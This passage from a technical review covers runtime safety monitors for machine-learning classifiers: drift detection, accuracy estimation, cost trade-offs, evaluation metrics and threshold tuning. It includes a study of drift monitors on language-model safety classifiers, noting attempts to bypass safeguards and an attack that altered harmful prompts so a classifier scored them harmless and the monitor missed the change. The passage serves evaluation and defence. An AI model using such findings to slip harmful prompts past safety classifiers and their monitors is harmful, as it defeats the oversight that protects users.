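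Farhad and colleagues set the initial threshold to the distance between the misclassified test inputs and a sample of the training data. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the average KS distance was 0.083 for misclassified inputs and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. They then raised the threshold in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and checked how many good and bad batches it flagged.

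Most of the distance measures had workable thresholds on moderate driving, but the balance between detections and false alarms was much worse on dangerous driving. The test was also easier than real use would be, because good batches had an accuracy of 80% and bad batches had an accuracy of zero. A monitor in use would also have to deal with batches in between, such as one where half the outputs are wrong.

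Farhad and colleagues also trained a traffic-sign classifier that reached 99.73% accuracy. This left too few errors to test SafeML, so they removed one class from the classifier's scope, which lowered its accuracy to 97.5%. With enough samples, the distances then completely separated errors from correct outputs. But most of the errors were now signs from the removed class, so the result mainly shows that SafeML can detect a new class and provides little evidence about errors on familiar signs.

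SafeML's documentation still leaves the choice of buffer size and threshold to experts on each application. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends the method to quantum machine learning, describes threshold tuning as a remaining challenge. Developers who set thresholds for single inputs similarly have few errors to work from.

### Sliding windows over a classifier's scores

A drift test can track the classifier's scores, or explanations of its outputs, instead of the input features. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) does this with text classifiers that flag harmful prompts to language models.

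Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The monitor stored the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference. It then computed the KS distance between the reference and a sliding window of the same length containing the most recent scores. To set the threshold, Leong ran 50 streams without drift, recorded the largest distance in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values.

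The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Leong counted a shift as detected only if the first alarm came after the drift began and a paired stream without drift produced no alarm. By this standard, the monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts. It raised an alarm in every stream with drift, so the remaining runs failed because of false alarms.

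With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, by which point about 40% of the scores in the window came from the new prompts. With a window of 200, the delay was 45.6 prompts, or about 23% of the window. Detection probably required a smaller share of new prompts in the longer window because its distances fluctuate less by chance. Average delays ranged from 23.5 to 93.9 prompts depending on the classifier and the kind of shift.

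The monitor raised a false alarm in 2.0% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams without drift, depending on the classifier. At these rates, a service that handles 50,000 prompts a day would get roughly two to ten false alarms daily. More varied harmless traffic multiplied the false alarm rate by 5.4 unless Leong recalibrated the threshold on that traffic.

The experiment tested whether the monitor could detect a change in scores, not a fall in accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have scored the two sets very differently and triggered the alarm.

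Drift that affects only part of the traffic is harder to detect. In one of Leong's simulations, the KS monitor with a window of 100 reached 80% detection only when at least 20% of the prompts had shifted. A test called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time instead of discarding old ones, needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to detect a shift that small.

### Turning drift into an estimate of accuracy

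An operator deciding whether to switch off a classifier would rather know its current accuracy than how far its inputs are from the training data. Aslansefat and colleagues tried to convert SafeML's distances directly into accuracy estimates. The table shows their results on XOR, a simple artificial dataset with two classes. The true accuracy in the table is the lowest from ten rounds of testing.

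| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimate from KS distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 0.508 | 0.772 | 0.264 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.975 | 0.931 | 0.044 |
| Support vector machine | 0.979 | 0.931 | 0.048 |
| Decision tree | 0.987 | 0.928 | 0.059 |
| Random forest | 0.996 | 0.930 | 0.066 |

The estimate was far too high for the linear discriminant, the only classifier that performed badly. The other four estimates were almost identical, so they would not have helped to choose between those classifiers.

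A later approach, described in Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning*, fits a curve to 1,500 batches of 50 samples with progressively lower accuracy. The curve converts a new batch's distance into an estimated error rate. It may not hold for kinds of drift missing from those batches.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a classifier's accuracy on new data without needing examples of drift. ATC uses labelled data from the original distribution to find a confidence threshold such that the share of inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new inputs below that threshold is the estimated error rate on the new data. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 5% of the original data and 5% of its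 outputs there have a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 18% of its outputs on new data fall below 0.62, ATC estimates an accuracy of 82%.

A simpler method uses the classifier's average confidence as the estimate, but this is often too high because networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data. The table gives the average error of both methods in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The version of ATC in the table uses entropy to measure confidence.

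| New data | Error of average confidence | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The last three rows use broad classes made up of narrower ones. A classifier might be trained to recognize dogs from some breeds and then be given others. ATC was better than average confidence in every row, but an error of 11 or 18 points on new subgroups is too large for many decisions. If the estimate were 85%, the true accuracy could easily be below 70%.

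In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) use an OOD detector's alarms to estimate what share of the inputs has shifted, allowing for the detector's mistakes. They then average the classifier's accuracy on familiar and shifted data, weighted by each group's share of the inputs.

Suppose the detector flags 90% of shifted inputs and 10% of familiar ones, and currently flags 26% of all inputs. If p is the share of inputs that are shifted, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, so p is 20%. If the classifier is right on 95% of familiar inputs and 60% of shifted ones, its estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

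On five image datasets, these estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. The method requires developers to measure accuracy on labelled examples of shifted data. If they measure it on blurred images and the system then encounters snow, the estimate may be wrong even if the detector flags every snowy image. *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, describes a related method that predicts the network's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

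For some systems, a rough range for the classifier's accuracy is enough. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) add different combinations of haze and blur to traffic-sign images and measure a classifier's accuracy on each. They then train a second network to recognize which accuracy range an image's combination of haze and blur belongs to. In their example, the car drives normally if accuracy is above 70%, limits its speed between 40% and 70%, and ends autonomous driving below 40%.

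### Estimates that assume the wrong cause

Two causes can change the recorded data in the same way but affect accuracy differently. Leest and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. If recorded listening activity falls, customers may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a database fault may have replaced their activity with zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before.

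Each of the two estimation methods they compared assumes one of these causes. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled customers who resemble the current ones, so it assumes that customers with the same recorded activity are as likely to leave as before. Optimal transport matches each current record with an old labelled one and keeps the old label, so it assumes that only the recorded activity has changed.

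The table shows each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The first column of figures shows the error from assuming that the score had not changed.

| Actual cause | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
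| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong or both causes were present, its estimate was worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues therefore propose tracking data pipeline faults separately, reproducing them on old labelled data, and combining them with changes in the customers.

### When drift and accuracy diverge

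SafeML can hide drift because it groups inputs by the classifier's predictions. Suppose a classifier assigns readings up to 100 to class A and higher readings to class B. If the readings for class A drift upwards, those above 100 end up in group B, so group A's distance from the training data understates the drift. The misplaced readings may also look like ordinary low readings for class B. Checking the whole buffer without grouping would help, but that check would also react to a harmless change in how common each class is.

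Monitoring scores has a similar weakness, because a wrong score can look normal. Leong tested the monitor on 22 harmful prompts that an attack had altered so that one classifier scored them as harmless. The monitor for that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. This may be partly because 22 prompts are too few to change a window of 100 or 200 scores much.

Drift can also be harmless. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that some classifiers tolerate some drift, which makes distance a less useful guide to their accuracy. Leest and colleagues note that losing a whole group of columns may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating one important feature may affect it badly. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the distance is large would flag the missing columns and might miss the delay.

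The relationship between inputs and labels can change while the inputs stay the same. If a rival streaming service cuts its prices, customers may start to leave without first changing how they listen. The recorded data and the model's scores would look the same as before, so a monitor that uses only those could not detect the change, however large its window.

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Without assumptions about the classifier, one can work out its accuracy from unlabelled data only if the assumptions about the drift determine how inputs relate to labels in the new data. This means no single method can work for every kind of drift.

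Collecting some new labels avoids this problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies classifiers that output a set of possible labels, recommends doing so whenever the available data are not enough to answer the question. Halving the margin of error in estimated accuracy takes about four times as many labels. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, a random sample of 400 labelled inputs gives a margin of about 3 percentage points, and 1,600 give about 1.5.

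A monitor can reduce the labeling work by requesting labels only when it needs them. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that estimates accuracy without labels during gradual drift and requests labels when its estimate becomes too uncertain. In the paper's experiments, the method requested labels about 13 times in 100 steps on average.

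## How the base classifier's accuracy decides whether a monitor helps

A monitor is worth having only when the classifier's accuracy is within a certain range, because it discards some correct outputs as well as stopping some errors. If the classifier is very accurate, the monitor has few errors to stop but can still discard many correct outputs. If the classifier is poor, the errors that get past the monitor may do more harm than not using the classifier at all.

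### The break-even range

The range can be calculated from five quantities:

- a, the classifier's accuracy
- r, the monitor's recall
- f, its false alarm rate
- C, the cost of an accepted error
- k, the cost of any rejection, whether or not the output was wrong

Assume that accepted correct outputs cost nothing and that C is greater than k. The average cost per input is then:

- without a monitor: (1 − a)C
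- with the monitor: (1 − a)(1 − r)C + [(1 − a)r + af]k
- if the system rejects everything: k

Compared with having no monitor, each rejected error saves C − k and each false alarm adds k. The monitor comes out ahead when

(1 − a) / a > (f / r) · k / (C − k)

Compared with rejecting everything, each accepted correct output saves k and each accepted error adds C − k. Here the monitor comes out ahead when

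a / (1 − a) > ((1 − r) / (1 − f)) · (C − k) / k

The monitor in the earlier example, where the classifier had 95% accuracy, had r = 0.7 and f = 0.1. If an accepted error costs 10 and a rejection costs 1, the first condition holds for this monitor when the classifier's accuracy is below about 98.4%, and the second holds when it is above 75%. The table shows the total cost for 1,000 inputs.

| Accuracy | No monitor | With the monitor | Reject everything |
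|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,000 | 1,180 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 500 | 280 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 136 | 1,000 |

When the classifier is 99% accurate, the monitor stops seven errors, which lowers the total penalty by 63, but its 99 false alarms add 99. At 70% accuracy, the monitor removes most of the penalty from errors, but the 90 errors it misses still carry a penalty of 900.

These limits follow from the assumptions above and are not published cutoffs. They change with the penalties assumed. If the penalty for an accepted error is 100 instead of 10, the same monitor helps only when the classifier's accuracy is between 97.1% and 99.86%. At 95% accuracy, rejecting every input would then give a lower total penalty than using the monitor.

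The costs shift the range, but its width depends only on r and f. In the first example, the classifier gets 3 inputs right for each one it gets wrong at the lower limit, and 63 at the upper limit. The ratio between these odds is r(1 − f) / [f(1 − r)], which is 21 here. For a monitor that rejects at random, r equals f and the ratio is 1, so the range disappears.

The upper limit also applies to only one threshold. A developer with a 99% accurate classifier could raise the threshold until the monitor caught, say, 30% of errors with a false alarm rate of 1%. The cost per 1,000 inputs would then fall from 100 without a monitor to about 83.

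### Recall and false alarms as accuracy changes

The calculation treats r and f as fixed while accuracy varies. In practice, a change to the classifier or its inputs can change all three.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested 16 combinations of Android malware classifier and confidence score over 30 months, with the classifiers retrained every month on 400 newly labelled apps. On the main dataset, every classifier's F1 score fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month. The AUROC for detecting errors also fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, so the monitors tended to get worse at detecting errors as the classifiers made more of them.

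A classifier's performance can improve while its confidence gets worse at detecting errors, so tracking performance alone can miss the decline. On another dataset, with only 50 new labels a month, one classifier's F1 score rose by 1.8 points a month while the AUROC of its confidence for detecting errors fell from 0.76 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

Comparisons between image classifiers show no fixed relationship between accuracy and how well confidence scores separate correct predictions from errors, as measured by AUROC. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, examined 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, mostly using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the confidence score. Within a family of similar networks, accuracy and AUROC were often strongly correlated, positively in some families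 and negatively in others. Larger, more accurate networks had a higher AUROC in the DLA family and a lower one in the XCiT family.

One of the networks, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach 95% accuracy on its accepted outputs at any threshold. A less accurate transformer exceeded 95% whenever it accepted fewer than half of the images. A developer who needed 95% would have been better off with the transformer.

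This problem came from the confidence score and could be fixed. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, subtracted the average logit from each of the network's logits, divided the results by a measure of their size, and used the largest as the confidence score. They tuned the size measure on labelled images that the network had not trained on. EfficientNet-V2-XL could then accept 55.3% of images at an error rate of 2%. The less accurate transformer, with its original score, could accept 36.2% at the same error rate.

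Accuracy and the ranking of errors by confidence can also diverge during a single training run. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, saved copies of a CIFAR-100 network as it trained. The ranking improved throughout training for the images on which the finished network was least confident, but for those on which it was most confident, the ranking improved and then deteriorated, leaving the finished network among the worst copies. They suggest that late training concentrates on difficult images and disturbs confidence estimates that had already settled for easy ones.

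### When a better controller makes the system less safe

Improving the monitored model can increase the number of errors that get past the monitor if the monitor's recall falls fast enough. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulator. The monitored model was a neural network that drove the car, not a classifier. The monitor, which used no machine learning, measured the distance and relative speed of obstacles with a laser sensor and applied the emergency brake if a crash seemed imminent.

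They saved five versions of the controller during training and ran each on 2,400 trips. To measure the monitor's effect, they replayed each trip and allowed emergency braking only in the last two seconds before the original crash. The table shows the results in the easiest traffic conditions.

| Controller version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km, with monitor |
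|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Without the monitor, version 5 crashed 42% less often than version 2, but with the monitor it crashed slightly more often than version 2. The controller had apparently learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones that the monitor could not prevent. The effect was clearer with twice as many other vehicles on the road. Version 5 then crashed 26% less often than version 2 when neither had the monitor, and 18% more often when both did.

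Developers who measured the monitor's recall on version 2 and assumed that it still held for version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic conditions, when the actual rate was 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to retest the whole system after every change to the learned component.

The simulation shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is. All five controllers came from one training run, and even the best crashed about once every three and a half kilometres. Overall, the monitored car crashed much less often with version 5 than with version 1. Because the test allowed braking only immediately before a crash, the monitor could prevent accidents but not cause them.

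A monitor that uses the classifier's own confidence could be affected in the same way. More training may remove the low-confidence errors first and leave the high-confidence ones, which the monitor is least likely to reject.

### Measured effects on whole systems

In the malware study, Herzog and colleagues also compared the F1 score on accepted apps with the F1 score on all apps. Each month they set a threshold intended to reject 400 apps, about 12% of the month's arrivals. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the score was lower on the accepted apps.

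This is possible because F1 doesn't count correctly labelled harmless apps, and about 90% of the apps were harmless. A monitor that rejects many borderline but correct malware detections lowers F1 even if it also removes errors. Whether rejection raised or lowered F1 could also depend on the score the monitor used. For one classifier, rejecting by MSP lowered F1 by 13.3 points, while rejecting by a score based on similar training apps raised it by 4.1 points. Both scores were applied to the same predictions, but the second rejected more apps (16.2% compared with 10.2%).

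Other researchers describe monitors as safety wrappers, which turn a classifier's errors into omissions. The system can detect a missing output, whereas a wrong label looks like any other label. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) presents a wrapper called SPROUT that needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It computes nine kinds of uncertainty measure, including the MSP, entropy and the agreement of other classifiers. It then uses a second model, trained on more than 13 million examples from 29 datasets, to decide whether to omit the output.

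They tested SPROUT on eight classifiers and four datasets that they had kept out of that training. Two datasets contained network traffic, one contained handwritten digits, and one contained fingerprint data with spoofing attacks. The table shows two of the results with the earlier costs of 10 and 1 applied.

| | Logistic regression, network traffic | Decision tree, other network traffic |
|---|---|---|
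| Accuracy before wrapping | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Errors accepted after wrapping, share of all inputs | 0% | 7.4% |
| Correct outputs omitted, share of all inputs | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| Cost per 1,000 inputs, no wrapper | 2,263 | 1,480 |
| Cost per 1,000 inputs, with wrapper | 226 | 864 |

At these costs, both wrappers improve on the unmonitored classifiers, and both cost less than the 1,000 for rejecting everything. The margin is small for the decision tree. Its wrapper has a recall of about 50% and a false alarm rate of about 6%, and would cost more than rejecting everything if the tree's accuracy were below about 83%.

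The perfect result for logistic regression may be due more to that classifier's weakness than to the wrapper. SPROUT uses several other classifiers, some much stronger than logistic regression. Measures based on these classifiers account for 87% of the total input importance in SPROUT's deciding model. If a stronger classifier is available to check every output, a developer could use it to make the predictions instead. Zoppi and colleagues also acknowledge that some measures take a lot of computing time.

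A wrapper can never increase the share of all inputs that receive a correct output, because it only removes outputs. For the decision tree, that share fell from 85.2% to 80.2%, but accuracy among the accepted outputs rose to about 92%. A claim that a monitor improves accuracy is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is stated.

*Safety Monitoring for Machine Learning in Critical Applications* (Carvalho, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, compared classifiers with and without monitors on nine datasets. The base classifiers were a support vector machine and a neural network. The five monitors used three approaches: a second model trained to predict errors, the distance to the boundary between classes, and clusters showing which regions the training data covered. When the monitor predicted an error, the system gave no output.

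The comparisons allowed a false alarm rate of up to 15%. At the costs used above, a monitor with a 15% false alarm rate needs only about 32% recall to be worth using on a classifier with 95% accuracy. If the classifier has 99% accuracy, even 100% recall would not be enough. The same limit on false alarms can therefore be reasonable for some datasets and far too loose for others.

Some earlier results were much worse. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues tested three monitors on 79 datasets covering new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, altered conditions and adversarial attacks. One monitor tried to reconstruct the input, one was a version of the box monitor, and the third was ODIN. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than random ones.

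They also measured the effect on familiar images, using a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for random ones. The traffic sign classifier scored 0.96 alone and 0.50 to 0.64 with a monitor, while the CIFAR-10 classifier scored 0.74 alone and 0.53 to 0.64 with one. Monitors lowered the score of the more accurate classifier more, as the break-even calculation would suggest, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

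This benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. It used LeNet, a small network with about 100,000 parameters, as its base classifier and did not include the plain MSP. In Kalita and Singh's more recent tests on CIFAR-10 networks, the MSP did far better than chance. The poor result is also partly due to the thresholds. In the traffic-sign tests the paper lists, ODIN flagged 85% to 100% of familiar images.

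### AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC

The classifier's accuracy also complicates comparisons between monitors. The AUROC doesn't depend on how many errors the classifier makes, but several other measures combine accuracy and the quality of the monitor's ranking in a single number.

The most common measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all the steps when outputs are accepted one at a time, from most to least confident. Excess AURC is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking of the same outputs. Geifman and colleagues introduced both measures, and the "ranking gap" reported earlier for CIFAR-100 networks is excess AURC.

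In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It averages the residual hazard, which is the number of accepted errors divided by all inputs, instead of the selective risk, which divides by only the accepted inputs. Lower is better for all three measures.

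Suppose a classifier gets 8 of 10 inputs right. The table shows three possible rankings, where position 1 is the most confident output.

| Positions of the two errors | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.11 |
| 9 and 10 (perfect ranking) | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.03 |

The first two rankings have the same accuracy, AUROC and AUGRC, but the first has twice the AURC of the second. An error in first place makes the selective risk 100% at the first step, 50% at the second and 33% at the third.

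This sensitivity affects real comparisons. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of errors had the better AURC. The other method made 446 errors, and a few very confident ones raised its AURC enough to reverse the order. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabelled.

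Herzog and colleagues still prefer excess AURC for malware, because a monitor is least likely to stop very confident errors. They found that AUGRC ranked their methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. AURC seems reasonable when very confident errors are a particular concern and the test labels are reliable, but AUGRC is safer when some labels may be wrong.

None of these measures makes classifiers of different accuracy directly comparable. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, points out that a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its confidence separates them perfectly from correct outputs. For AUGRC, the effect of accuracy can be written out. On a large test set,

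AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

A classifier with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 has an AUGRC of 0.011. One with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95 has an AUGRC of 0.028, so it looks worse despite ranking its errors much better.

Researchers disagree over whether excess AURC solves this problem. Geifman and colleagues introduced it to allow meaningful comparisons across classification problems, but Galil and colleagues, Traub and colleagues, and Herzog and colleagues all say that it still depends on the classifier's error rate.

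A simple calculation supports the critics. If a monitor ranks outputs at random, the selective risk equals the error rate e at every coverage, so the AURC is also e. Geifman and colleagues give the AURC of a perfect ranking as approximately e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). Subtracting this from e gives an excess of about −(1 − e) ln(1 − e), which is 0.049 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 0.179 for one with 80% accuracy. The second monitor's excess is almost four times as large, although both monitors rank at random and are equally useless.

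Excess AURC remains valid for comparing scores on a single classifier, where it always ranks them in the same order as AURC because it subtracts the same amount for every score. Comparisons between classifiers need both accuracy and AUROC, or the coverage that each classifier reaches at a required error rate. Cattelan and Silva found that once they had tuned the confidence scores of 84 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy almost entirely determined AURC. Differences in AURC between networks may therefore reveal little about their monitors.

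Even a measure that perfectly separated accuracy from ranking would not be enough to decide which system to use. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict stock prices. Model A is right 95% of the time but gives every prediction the same confidence. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence perfectly separates its correct predictions from its errors. Model A has the better AURC, while Model B has the better AUROC.

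With the costs used earlier, 1,000 predictions from A without a monitor cost 500, while B with a perfect monitor costs 600 because it rejects 600 predictions. B would be cheaper if an accepted error cost more than 12 times as much as a rejection. None of these measures includes the ratio of those two costs.

They also treat all errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026), which concerns language models, proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and therefore the same AURC, but differ in how serious their accepted errors are. The system with the worse overall outcome can even have the better AURC.

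### What separates a classifier from the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot ask why a classifier with a monitor falls short of a perfect ranking. With a perfect ranking, a classifier with 80% accuracy could accept 80% of inputs without a single error. At 90% coverage, its accuracy on the accepted inputs could be at most 80 / 90, or 88.9%. Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap between this ideal and the actual accuracy is at most the sum of five terms.

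| Term | Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The input does not fully determine the correct label | Additional or repeated labels |
| Limited capacity | The model is too simple for the task | A larger model, or training by a stronger one |
| Ranking error | The score puts some errors ahead of outputs more likely to be correct | A better score, such as one from an ensemble |
| Sampling error | The test data are limited | More validation data |
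| Training and drift | Training is imperfect, or conditions have changed | Training that is robust to the change |

Only the third term measures how well the monitor's score orders the outputs. The first two depend mainly on the data and the classifier, so if they are large, replacing the score may not help much. Similarly, under the headroom law, a new score helps less when the existing one already ranks errors well.

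Rabanser and Papernot varied the causes one at a time. On CIFAR-100 and on photos of cars, simpler networks had larger gaps than more powerful ones. On versions of the CIFAR datasets relabelled by several people, the gap was larger for images that the labellers disagreed on more. The gap also grew as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily. A cancer classifier showed a further gap on data from a different hospital.

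The five terms cannot show exactly where a particular gap comes from. Their sum is an upper limit, so the actual gap may be much smaller, and one change can affect several terms. For example, a more powerful network may make fewer errors and also produce better confidence scores. Excess AURC is an average of this gap, so comparing the gap between networks of different accuracy raises the same problem as before. The analysis also counts every error equally.

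### Too few errors to test a monitor

The upper end of the break-even range is the hardest to check, because an accurate classifier makes few errors on which to measure the monitor's recall. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes about 10 errors on 1,000 labelled inputs. If the monitor rejects 7 of those 10, its measured recall is 70%, but the margin of error is about 28 percentage points, so the true recall could easily be 45% or 90%.

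Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 320 errors. The table shows roughly how many labelled inputs a developer would need to find that many errors.

| Accuracy | Labelled inputs needed for 320 errors |
|---|---|
| 95% | 6,400 |
| 99% | 32,000 |
| 99.9% | 320,000 |

A monitor's false alarm rate is much easier to measure than its error detection rate, because the classifier is correct on almost every test input. A developer may therefore know precisely how often the monitor rejects correct outputs but have only a vague idea of how many errors it stops.

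Researchers often work around the shortage of errors by making failures more likely. Terrosi and colleagues used an immature controller to get enough crashes to count, and Farhad and colleagues removed a class from a traffic-sign classifier that was otherwise too accurate to test their monitor. Developers can also blur images or add noise until the classifier fails more often. But recall measured this way applies to these induced errors, which may differ in kind from the few that an accurate classifier makes in normal use.

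## Setting the rejection threshold and the standard a monitor must meet

A monitor's score ranks outputs from least to most suspect. Developers have to choose the score at which rejection starts and decide how well the monitor must perform before they deploy it. These decisions are separate because even a monitor that makes the system worse has a best threshold.

### Accepting a fixed share of familiar inputs

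The simplest method is to run the monitor on familiar data that the classifier was not trained on and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores, so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar inputs. This method needs no labels or examples of errors, which is largely why it is popular.

A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs rejects 50 of every 1,000, however often the classifier is wrong. If the classifier is 99% accurate, it makes about 10 errors on those 1,000 inputs, so at least 40 of the 50 rejections are false alarms. If it is 80% accurate, it makes about 200 errors, and at least 150 of them get through even if every rejected input is an error.

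### Searching for the best threshold

With labelled outputs, a developer can search for a threshold instead. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Compute the monitor score of every output in a labelled tuning set and sort the outputs by score.
2. Choose a measure of performance.
3. Calculate the measure with the threshold at each position in the list.
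4. Put the threshold at the position with the best result.

A common measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected outputs that are errors) and recall. Another is the g-mean, the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct outputs accepted:

g-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

The table shows a search on ten invented outputs. Seven are errors, as might happen if most of the tuning images were corrupted. Each row rejects one more output than the row above.

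| Lowest score rejected | That output is | Errors rejected (of 7) | Correct outputs rejected (of 3) | F1 | g-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | an error | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.65 | an error | 2 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 0.58 | an error | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.51 | correct | 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.44 | an error | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 0.38 | an error | 5 | 1 | 0.77 | **0.69** |
| 0.27 | correct | 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
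| 0.19 | correct | 5 | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.08 | an error | 6 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.03 | an error | 7 | 3 | **0.82** | 0 |

The g-mean is highest with a threshold between 0.27 and 0.38, while F1 is highest when the monitor rejects everything. Rejecting everything gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of tuning outputs that are errors. That is 0.82 when p is 70% and 0.10 when p is 5%. The g-mean of a monitor that rejects everything is always zero.

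The g-mean, though, ignores how common errors are in use. Suppose the recall and false alarm rates in the table also held for a classifier with 95% accuracy, with the earlier costs of 10 for an accepted error and 1 for a rejection. The g-mean's threshold would then cost 495 per 1,000 inputs, compared with 500 without a monitor. Rejecting only scores of 0.58 and above would cost 307. A developer who can state the costs should therefore search for the threshold with the lowest cost, using the error rate expected in use and far more than ten outputs.

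### Tuning without knowing the threat

Dang and colleagues tested how much the choice of tuning data matters. Their set-up resembled the one Guérin and colleagues used for the perfect OOD detector, with three image datasets, two networks and nine threats (new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks). They combined each dataset and network with each of four scores (the MSP, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and the box monitor), which gave 24 monitors, and tested these on one threat at a time.

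For every monitor and threat, they set the threshold on four kinds of tuning data:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat in the test
- familiar images and the eight other threats
- familiar images and all nine threats

When Dang and colleagues chose the rejection threshold by F1, it rejected every test image in 116 of 864 runs (13%). They attribute this to the imbalance between errors and correct outputs in the tuning data. They tried repeating examples from the smaller group until errors made up 40% to 60% of the tuning data and then maximizing F1, and they also tried using the g-mean instead of F1. Maximizing F1 on the rebalanced data generally gave higher recall, while the g-mean gave fewer false alarms.

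Tuning the threshold on familiar images and the actual threat worked best, but a developer can do that only if the threat is known in advance. Otherwise, the best choice was to tune on familiar images alone and maximize the g-mean. Adding the eight other threats to the tuning data did not help. With those included, adding the actual threat made no significant difference either, apparently because the others diluted its effect.

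They illustrate this with a Mahalanobis monitor on CIFAR-10 under an adversarial attack, with thresholds chosen by the g-mean.

| Tuning data | Recall | False alarm rate | g-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images only | 91% | 32% | 0.787 |
| Familiar images and this attack | 88% | 29% | 0.791 |
| Familiar images and eight other threats | 61% | 16% | 0.719 |

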